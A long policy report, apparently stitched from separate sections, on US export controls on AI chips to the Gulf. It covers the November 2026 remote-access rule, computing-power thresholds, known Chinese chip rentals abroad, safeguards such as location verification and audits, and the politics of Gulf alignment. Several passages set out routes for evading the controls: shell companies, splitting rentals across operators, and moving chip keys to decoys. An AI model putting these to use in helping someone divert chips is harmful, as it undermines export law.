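Congress tried to give BIS direct authority over remote access. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In May, the Carnegie Endowment described resistance to the bill from industry and from foreign governments, which were wary of such broad American power over a cross-border service. BIS then issued a rule under its existing powers.

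### The headquarters rule

The licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced for Chinese-headquartered companies in November 2023 dealt with a different problem, which was that a company in Shenzhen could otherwise have had the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Dubai.

The headquarters rule made it harder for Chinese companies to own chips in the Gulf, but it did not stop them from renting. If an Emirati company bought the servers and the Shenzhen company only logged in to them, the recipient was Emirati. The rule may even have encouraged renting, since renting was now easier than owning.

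The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement into a different section of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS took until 31 May 2026 to publish guidance confirming that it was still enforcing the older requirement everywhere outside the United States.

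The guidance does not name the UAE. The doubt mattered most in places with no licence requirement of their own, which then included Malaysia and Singapore, and exporters had asked about Chinese-owned companies there. The UAE was still in country group D:4, so a sale to a company in Dubai needed a licence regardless of who owned the company. The guidance became more relevant to the UAE six weeks later, when BIS moved the country to A:5, because it meant that Chinese-owned companies there could not claim the new status exempted them from the licence requirement.

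BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Rentals could therefore continue for the time being.

### The November 2026 rule

The new control is in section 744.24 of the US export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but BIS can still revise it in response to public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

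A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced computing items if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule applies whether those customers train models or run finished ones. BIS sets the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 TPP and decides each application case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

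Under US export rules, a company "knows" something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's decision to ignore facts or avoid learning them. A Riyadh operator therefore takes a legal risk if it accepts a large order from a new Singapore company and deliberately doesn't ask who owns the company.

Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several connected data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company runs 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi and 500 in Dubai as a single service, and a Chinese customer rents them all, BIS would count 1,000.

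The rule also applies when chips are put to a new use without being shipped again. Suppose a Saudi company imports 5,000 chips for local hospitals and banks, loses some of those customers and rents 1,000 of the chips to a developer in Beijing. The chips stay where they are, but the company needs a licence before the rental begins, even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. This closes much of the gap in the older controls. The rule could also apply to A100s that arrived in the Gulf before those controls took effect.

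Operators that were already supplying more than the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a Gulf company that depends on further shipments. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, so a slow decision by BIS could interrupt a service even if the operator applied at once.

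BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, because it considers them less of a threat. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend videos, but its engineers could use the same chips to train a language model. The operator would have to check what they were running, which is harder than checking the customer's identity.

The rule also does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, because selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. The bill in Congress would cover some of these rentals.

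If BIS challenged a rental that predates the rule, the Gulf company that supplied the chips could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defence.

### The threshold in chips

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of the chips to exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

Nvidia's GB300 is fastest with 4-bit numbers, performing about 15,000 trillion operations a second. That gives each chip a TPP of 60,000, so a customer reaches the limit with only 200 chips, which fit in three racks.

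| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Training power at the limit, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 | About 760 |
| H100 | 15,832 | About 760 | About 760 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | About 760 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | About 500 |

The last column compares the chips at the 8-bit or 16-bit precision that developers mostly use for training. TPP counts a chip's best result at any precision, so the GB300 gets a high score for 4-bit speed that most training runs don't use. A Chinese customer staying under the limit would get about 50% more training power from older H100s than from GB300s. That advantage will shrink if developers learn to train reliably at 4-bit precision.

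Washington approved 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Each company's chips total 2.1 billion TPP, 175 times the limit, so either company could rent only about 0.6% of its chips to Chinese customers without a further licence. Their existing licences may well be stricter.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have been more generous to small buyers than the new rule. It let exporters ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to a recipient in an eligible country without an individual licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The comparison is rough because that allowance capped a recipient's annual imports, while the new rule caps what customers can use at one time.

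### What a customer could train below the limit

The rule limits how many chips a customer uses but not how long it uses them. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s. A developer renting 757 H100s, the largest number under the limit, could do the same amount of computing in about five months.

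Training a leading model on 757 H100s would be impractical. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If 757 H100s ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would need more than 50 years to perform that many. The limit therefore prevents the largest training runs, as BIS intended.

It does less to prevent other uses. A Chinese company with several hundred H100s could adapt an existing open-weight model, test new training methods on small models or generate artificial training data. It could then use the results in a much larger training run in China.

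A customer could also rent from several operators. Renting 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha would give it 2,100, slightly more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. Training a single model across the three sites would be slow, because the chips would have to exchange corrections over long distances, but separate experiments would run well. If the customer used its own software to make the sites work together, BIS might consider them linked, but the operators might not know about one another.

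The limit's effect also depends on how BIS adds up customers' computing power. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each in one building exceed the limit only if BIS counts their chips together. A cautious operator would count them together, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers advise industry to comment on both the threshold and how BIS aggregates computing power.

### How the rule applies in the Gulf

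The new control still applies to recipients on the UAE's approved list. The list removes a licence requirement based on the country, but section 744.24 depends on what happens to the chips after they arrive. Microsoft can import 10,000 GB300s into Abu Dhabi without a licence, but if it knows that it will rent 500 of them to Alibaba, its supplier needs one. The same applies to G42, and would apply to an Emirati government agency that rented out spare computing power.

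BIS named Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as diversion risks but left out the UAE. This must be partly because those five had no general licence requirement, whereas private companies in the UAE already needed a licence unless they were on the list. Adding the UAE would have changed little unless BIS also cancelled the exemptions it had granted four months earlier. The known smuggling cases also involved Southeast Asia, and Washington had just rewarded the UAE for its help in the war with Iran. BIS's decision is therefore weak evidence that chips are safer in the UAE than in those five countries.

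The five countries have easier terms than the UAE in one respect. Any company headquartered in the United States can receive chips in those countries without a licence if it files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In the UAE, only eight named American companies and their subsidiaries can do this, so a smaller American cloud company could ship servers to Johor more easily than to Dubai.

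In the other five Gulf states, BIS could already forbid Chinese customers as a condition of each chip licence. The new rule matters there mainly for chips that arrived without such a condition.

BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or to move them to a lower country group. A downgrade is a particular risk for the UAE, which has only just joined group A:5.

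### Who has rented American chips

Some of the known rentals were well above the new limit. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases to train AI models on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight H100s, they had about 2,400 chips, roughly three times the limit. Together the drives held 80 terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection and about a week over a 1-gigabit connection.

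In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Indonesia, where the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use them. Each chip had 40,000 TPP, nearly eight times the limit. That month the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

ByteDance has also rented chips in Europe. Bloomberg reported that the British company Nscale needs a licence to keep supplying ByteDance from data centres in Norway and Iceland, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. ByteDance rents through a Singapore unit, which shows why BIS looks at a customer's ultimate parent. ByteDance once accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue.

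Qatar's Ooredoo part-owns Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the company that bought the chips in the Indonesian case. A Gulf company can therefore have a stake in this business without any chips entering the Gulf, though the ownership doesn't show that anyone in Doha chose the customer.

Inside the Gulf, the arrangements that come closest to renting are partnerships:

- SenseTime's Saudi venture may need a licence for its AI cluster if the chips are American and SenseTime's own engineers in China can use them.
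- If MiniMax trained Humain's Arabic model on American chips in a Saudi data centre, Humain was supplying a Chinese company with computing power. Running the finished model for Saudi customers is different, because the computing then serves Humain and its clients.
- Alibaba's Saudi cloud venture is not a Chinese-headquartered company, because stc holds the majority, but if it rented a large cluster to Alibaba, Alibaba would count as a Chinese customer.

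These examples show that a Gulf operator would often find Chinese customers among companies it already works with, and that it could be hard to distinguish a rental from a partnership. None of them is evidence of a large rental.

A Gulf operator with a waiting list of American and local customers has little reason to risk its next licence by serving a Chinese customer. But an operator that has borrowed heavily to build data centres it can't fill will find a ByteDance contract very attractive, as Nscale's experience suggests.

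### The objections

Cloud companies can reasonably complain that the knowledge standard is hard to apply. A chip exporter deals with a buyer once and can ask where the goods are going, but a cloud company may have thousands of customers, including resellers with customers of their own, and its business changes every week. BIS has used the same definition of knowledge for decades, so exporters' lawyers understand it, but few Gulf data-centre companies have had to apply it to their own customers. The threshold makes this easier, because an operator only needs to look closely at the few customers that rent hundreds of chips, directly or through a reseller.

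Shell companies are a more serious weakness. Suppose a Chinese developer pays an Emirati businessman to register a company in Sharjah, rent 2,000 H100s and pass on the login details. On paper, the customer has no Chinese parent. The rule forbids this because it covers indirect access and computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company. But the operator can't stop the arrangement until it discovers it.

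A related measure, the Affiliates Rule, would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it again, to 10 January 2027. The delay matters less for AI chips because the headquarters rule already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Neither rule would catch a nominee who hides the real owner.

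Gulf operators will lose some business. Chinese technology companies are among the few customers anywhere that can fill a large data centre, and Gulf governments may resent American officials deciding who can rent space in Riyadh. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objected that an earlier version of the bill in Congress would probably also limit AI development in the United States. Washington can answer that Gulf buyers accepted conditions when they bought the chips, and that BIS will consider each application rather than refuse anyone outright.

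Case-by-case review also fits the January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China. It would have been odd to ban a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Riyadh that it might receive in Shanghai. The terms of that policy, published in the Federal Register, already require the Chinese buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. The drawback of case-by-case review is that operators can't predict whether a request will be approved, and a future administration could approve or refuse almost everything.

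The rule's origin adds to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret another department's text, and operators with a February deadline need answers soon.

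The last objection is that the rule will help Huawei. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in the Gulf keeps writing software for Nvidia. If it can't rent them, it has more reason to adapt that software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei gains both a customer and engineers who can find faults in its products. This effect is probably small in the short run, because Huawei is already short of chips and extra orders don't help it. Once its output grows, Huawei could offer Ascend clusters in Riyadh to the Chinese companies that American rules had barred from renting Nvidia chips, and a Saudi operator with empty data center halls might be glad to house them.

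## How could diversion be prevented or detected?

Different kinds of diversion require different safeguards. An inspector can check whether chips are still in Abu Dhabi, but usually only the company running them can tell who is using them remotely. Gulf operators have promised both kinds of check but have published little evidence of whether they work.

The table follows a chip from the licence application to a possible prosecution.

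| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses | Who does it in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Buyers who won't accept US terms | Buyers who accept the terms and break them | BIS |
| Shipping records | Missing or misdirected deliveries | Forged papers and later resale | Exporters, customs services, BIS |
| Physical inspection | Missing chips | Remote users and good fakes | BIS, operators' own staff |
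| Custody by a US operator | Theft or resale by a local partner | A Chinese tenant the operator accepts | Microsoft, Oracle and others |
| Know-your-customer checks | Chinese owners named in company records | Owners who hide behind a nominee | Exporters and cloud companies |
| Workload monitoring | Unexpectedly large jobs | What a job is for | Operators |
| Audits and penalties | Violations that leave a record | Violations that nobody finds | US government |

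### Licence conditions and shipping records

BIS can write conditions into a chip licence, such as who may log in and how often the buyer must report. The security and reporting terms attached to G42's and Humain's chips are confidential, so outsiders can't compare what either company reports with what it promised.

These conditions apply only under a licence, and G42 can now receive new chips without one. The Federal Register's list of approved recipients does not require G42 to count its chips or report on its customers. For new shipments, Washington must rely on its general rules and on promises that G42 or the Emirati government has made elsewhere. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department linked continued Emirati access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

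BIS already had a stricter model, the Data Center Validated End-User programme. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes it in *U.S. AI Statecraft* as a voluntary scheme for operators that BIS has approved in advance. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), those operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could add the same duties to the Emirati list without bringing back licences.

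Shipping records are the next check. If a manufacturer sends 100 servers to Riyadh, the invoice, air waybill, warehouse receipt and owner's inventory should all match. American exporters also file details electronically before the goods leave, in records that are open to BIS and US customs but not to the public.

Avellar and Grunewald consider document checks weak on their own, because people forge papers and chips become harder to trace once a reseller is involved. A handful of large distributors supply many small resellers, and Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knew of the plan. American authorities have therefore hidden tracking devices in some high-risk chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers work even when paperwork is forged, but they help only with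 shipments that officials already suspect.

### Inspections and BIS's capacity

An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 1% of a company's 35,000 chips were missing, a check of 100 serial numbers would find a gap about 63% of the time, and a check of 300 would find one about 95% of the time. This works only if the inspector has a reliable list of the chips that should be there and can recognise a fake. The dummy machines in the Super Micro case allegedly carried copied serial-number stickers, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

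BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities. In the early 2020s, BIS completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide, on every kind of controlled item. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million it had in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald think this would still be too little. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

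They also propose cheaper substitutes for a visit. In a video walkthrough, the auditor guards against AI-faked live video by telling staff which rack to open or asking them to hold up a code. In a random return request, BIS names a chip and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or consulate.

Return requests may burden Gulf operators more than Avellar and Grunewald expect. They predict a small burden because a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that the operator was already replacing about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 35,000 chips replaces about 160 a year, so 300 return requests would nearly triple the number it had to remove. The chips in the study were also older models, A100s and H100s. GB300s sit four to a tray, so a request for one would probably take four out of service.

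### What the operators have promised

Microsoft controls its own servers in Abu Dhabi, so its staff can count the chips, which guards against a landlord or local partner selling them. Microsoft and G42 also signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in 2024, after consulting the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says it covers security, export rules and customer checks, but the text isn't public.

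G42 says it keeps American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with guarded buildings, restricted logins, staff screening, constant logging and separation from its other systems. It says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company release carried by AAP, describes the environment as approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

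In 2026 G42 announced a further plan for a "common operating picture" to show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But in the statement that Bloomberg Government reported in April, the State Department called only the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" and said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the rest.

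An inspector inside a Humain data centre could check in an afternoon whether the company has kept its promise not to buy Huawei equipment.

Outsiders can check much less. Satellite photographs show how large a data centre is and roughly how much power it could use, and anyone can read the NIST catalogue to see what G42's controls ought to be. But the companies keep private the customer lists, access logs and audit results that would reveal diversion. G42 could publish an independent auditor's yearly chip count without exposing its customers.

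### Checking customers and workloads

In a basic know-your-customer check, a provider collects a company's name, address, registration and accounts. For risky customers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the provider also trace the ultimate owners, ask where the chips will be and what they are for, and screen the names against US restriction lists. Commercial databases can do much of this automatically. They would find a Chinese shareholder listed in a company register but would miss one whose shares are held in a nominee's name.

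Comparing a customer's order with its business can help identify possible diversion. An order for 2,000 H100s from a small property company should prompt questions, though a careful evader would set up an AI company instead. Gulf operators have had their own reason to question customers since November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for large rentals to Chinese companies.

A provider can also measure how much computing each customer uses by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what DeepSeek needed to train V3. An auditor could check the result against bills and power use. To catch a customer that splits its work among several providers, the providers would have to share information, as banks do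 to detect fraud.

This measures the size of a job but not its purpose. Researchers have proposed more intrusive methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls counting operations on the chip itself the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers separate devices that would read the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' electricity use, and compare the results with what the operator declared. These could work with existing chips, but a bank or ministry might not want anyone reading its data. G42 intends to track computing use cryptographically, though its announcement doesn't explain how it would tell a permitted job from a forbidden one.

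### Penalties

A wilful violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Under the earlier assumptions for a 5% loss, someone who diverted 1,750 GB300s would make $44 million to $88 million and risk a maximum civil fine of $175 million. If that fine were the only risk, the scheme would be profitable on average unless the chance of being fined exceeded roughly 25% to 50%.

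The United States has no extradition treaty with any of the six Gulf states, so a prosecutor may have to wait for a suspect to travel abroad. The threat of losing future chips may restrain Humain but not a dishonest employee, so counting chips still matters.

### How to locate a chip by its reply time

Location verification uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

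Abu Dhabi is about 6,540 km from Shanghai, so a signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to make the round trip. The western edge of China is about 2,600 km away, which takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be anywhere in China.

It does not rule out Iran. The port of Bandar Abbas is about 360 km from Abu Dhabi, so a signal could make the round trip in less than 4 milliseconds. Showing that chips haven't gone there would require a server close to the data centre and a reply within a millisecond or two.

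A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may just mean that the network is busy. The method works only after somebody has installed and connected the chip, so a chip that goes missing on the way to Dubai never replies. The lack of a reply is useful only if BIS knows the chip should have been online.

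Above all, this test shows where a chip is but nothing about who is using it remotely. If a Chinese developer were renting chips in Riyadh, those chips would all pass. Tech Policy Press similarly objects that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### What the tests found

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed the method for export controls in 2024, and researchers have since demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested a version that any customer could run on a rented machine without special access. The first attempt timed signals from the machine to 30 known points. It could place the machine only to within 3,168 km of the nearest point, and it rejected 9 of 11 false locations.

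They did much better when 169 measuring devices around the world sent signals to a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After discarding one device whose reading was physically impossible, they estimated the machine's position to within 44 km of its claimed site and rejected all 11 false locations. The closest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. In another test the closest device was farther away, and the error grew to 270 km. A Gulf system would therefore need its own servers near Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and the other data-centre sites.

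The system also has to identify which chip is replying. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in a decoy in Riyadh and send the real chip to China. Tee and Happel (2026) suggest recognising chips by tiny manufacturing differences in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They tested 24 H200s and identified the right one 98.8% of the time from one measurement, and every time when they used the better of two measurements.

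This fingerprinting method isn't ready for a large data centre. An error rate of 1.2% would produce about 420 mistakes among 35,000 chips, and the rate would probably rise with so many chips to tell apart. Tee and Happel also have yet to show that the fingerprints stay stable over years and at different temperatures. An owner could also hide a chip's distance by making the program run slightly faster, because each measurement took about 2.9 seconds and the signal's round trip to Shanghai adds only about 2% to that.

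CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that timing checks, backed by inspections, are the most practical way to verify where chips are, but that the checks' "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. According to the paper, the checks will mainly generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. That seems right for the Gulf, where the big operators have known addresses and an inspector can follow up when a chip doesn't reply.

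### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data centres in December 2025. The customer installs a program that sends information about its chips to Nvidia's cloud, and TechSpot describes a dashboard that shows the operator where the chips are running. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. G42 could use the service to reassure BIS, but a smuggler would not install it.

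The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Its sponsor in the House, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in June. Within a year of the law passing, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The secretary could choose among:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
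- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the secretary trusts, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks based on reply times
- other methods that the secretary finds reliable.

The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft might only have to sign a statement for its chips in Abu Dhabi, while Humain might have to install location software. The requirement would apply when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would probably miss chips already in the Gulf until they changed hands.

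The bill does little about remote access. It directs the secretary to study ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" chips, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. The bill also calls for the secretary to recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the safeguards, which might interest Saudi Arabia.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, which gives a cheating company time to prepare. The word remains in the June text, but the secretary could still order unannounced visits, and probably should.

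### Objections and replies

Industry groups have objected that tracking is burdensome and unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips.

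Location verification looks inexpensive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million by 2031. These sums are far smaller than the value of a single large Gulf chip order, though inspections would cost extra.

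Some foreign buyers fear that their chips will contain a kill switch, a hidden way for Washington to turn them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but this is an overstatement. The bill's June text says only that nothing in it directs the secretary to require one, and it does not limit the secretary's other powers. A reply-time check does not need a kill switch, but Gulf governments could reasonably ask for a firmer promise.

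The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that location features could give hackers a new way in. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the feature simple and letting outsiders inspect the code, as Nvidia has done with its monitoring program.

The privacy objection is harder to answer in the Gulf. Timing a chip's replies gives only a rough distance and doesn't expose the data on it, but the bill would also let the secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user. After this year's attacks on data centres, Emirati commanders may not want a foreign agency to have a list of their computers' locations. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, which would limit what Nvidia learns but would not keep the results from BIS.

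In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or back doors. Transformer reports that some in the industry fear tracking will push foreign customers towards Huawei. Gulf operators would struggle to replace hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips with Huawei's soon, and G42 has already volunteered for closer tracking than the bill would require. Tracking might well deter Chinese companies that hoped to rent the Gulf's Nvidia chips, but Washington would probably not object to that.

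## Will Gulf alignment with the United States outlast the current leaders?

Gulf alignment with the United States will probably outlast the current leaders as long as American chips stay well ahead of Chinese ones, though the terms could change a lot. A few men negotiated the Gulf's access to those chips, and part of their agreement depends on little more than their personal relations. The data centres, software and missile defences will remain after these men leave office. But AI chips need replacing every few years, so later rulers will have regular chances to reconsider.

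### The men behind the deals

Two brothers run the UAE's technology policy. Mohammed bin Zayed, the president, is 65 and has effectively led the country since about 2014. Tahnoun bin Zayed is his national security adviser and also chairs G42 and MGX. Tahnoun therefore both answers American concerns about Chinese spying and oversees the companies that want American chips. When Washington objected to G42's Chinese suppliers, he could weigh both interests himself. If a different person held each of his jobs, a security agency might keep a cheap Chinese system even if G42 lost its American chips as a result.

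Mohammed bin Salman has concentrated power in much the same way in Saudi Arabia. He is crown prince and prime minister, and he chairs the sovereign wealth fund and Humain. At 41 he could rule for decades, but the kingdom has had no deputy crown prince since 2017, so it is unclear who would succeed him.

A new ruler might still change less than this suggests, because policy has already shifted widely under the current ones. Mohammed bin Zayed was in charge both in 2021, when the UAE kept Huawei and suspended the F-35 talks, and in 2023, when G42 promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. In March 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that he and Mohammed bin Salman had both declined calls from President Biden. Neither man has become noticeably warmer toward Washington since. Policy changed because Washington controlled the advanced chips they badly wanted, and their successors would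 want them too.

Alignment probably depends more on individual leaders on the American side. Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025. That November, he and the Saudi crown prince presided over a business forum as their governments announced a "strategic artificial intelligence partnership", according to Energy Daily. The Commerce Department approved chips for Humain and G42 the same day. But by July 2026 the two men were at odds. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and his successor could revoke both the UAE's chip exemptions and the order promising to defend Qatar.

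### MGX and the Trump stablecoin

In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It paid in USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer usually puts the buyer's dollars into safe assets, such as US Treasury bills, and keeps the interest. If nobody cashed in the tokens for a year and the $2 billion earned 4% in Treasury bills, World Liberty would earn $80 million before costs.

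The payment became a political problem for the UAE in July 2026, when BIS promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision "corrupt", according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty and that Trump had made $263 million from the deal. She and other Democrats asked for hearings on whether Emirati investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms.

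The Commerce Department gave different reasons for the rule, namely the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war against Iran. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the money had influenced it. When the Wall Street Journal reported the 49% stake in early 2026, Trump said he didn't know about it and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said he had played no part in the deal.

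World Liberty announced the Binance payment two weeks before the United States and the UAE made their AI agreement of May 2025. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence because the Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner and supported Microsoft's investment in G42, with no stablecoin involved. These older ties explain the exemption for Emirati government agencies well, but they are a weaker explanation for the sentence about MGX, which mainly invests in AI companies.

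Even if the money bought nothing, it has made Emirati chip access a partisan issue. A Democratic president could cancel the exemptions on ethical grounds, without any evidence of chip diversion. The Emiratis may have gained a few years of goodwill from one administration but lost the goodwill of the next.

Warren also wanted to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about the rule. She may be able to on 17 December 2026, when the committee expects him to testify. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The hearing will be about Nvidia chips in China, but senators can also ask about MGX.

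### What would survive a change of leaders

Missile defence is the hardest thing to replace. The UAE ordered its American THAAD system, which shoots down ballistic missiles, in 2011 and still depends on it. An Emirati ruler who switched to a Chinese system would leave the country with weaker defences for years, within range of Iranian missiles.

American software creates a milder dependence. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. An engineer who moves a training program to another company's chips has to rewrite the parts that depend on CUDA, find out why the new version is slow and check that it still gives the right answers. A popular trained model is much easier to move, because somebody has often done the work already.

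American companies also own and run part of the Gulf's AI industry. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain in November 2025, according to Hancock. The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is ten times as large, and Stargate UAE would take up only a fifth of it. A future ruler who wanted to bring in Chinese partners would first have to deal with American companies with contracts, staff and servers on the site.

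Gulf money also flows into the United States. MGX has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Humain is expanding into data centres in the United States. If relations collapsed, American courts and sanctions officials could reach those assets, and a Gulf government would find it hard to withdraw them quickly.

Humain's chip orders will also tie Saudi Arabia to Washington. Its plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips runs for three years from November 2025, so the company will need American approvals until late 2028, almost the end of Trump's term.

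### Why the lock-in is only partial

The American chips in a Gulf data centre wear out sooner than the building. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The remaining $15 billion to $25 billion pays for land, buildings, power, cooling and other equipment. If the building lasts 20 years and the chips last five, the owner will buy four sets of chips, for about $140 billion at constant prices. The building could house other chips after some refitting, so the owner could change supplier at each replacement.

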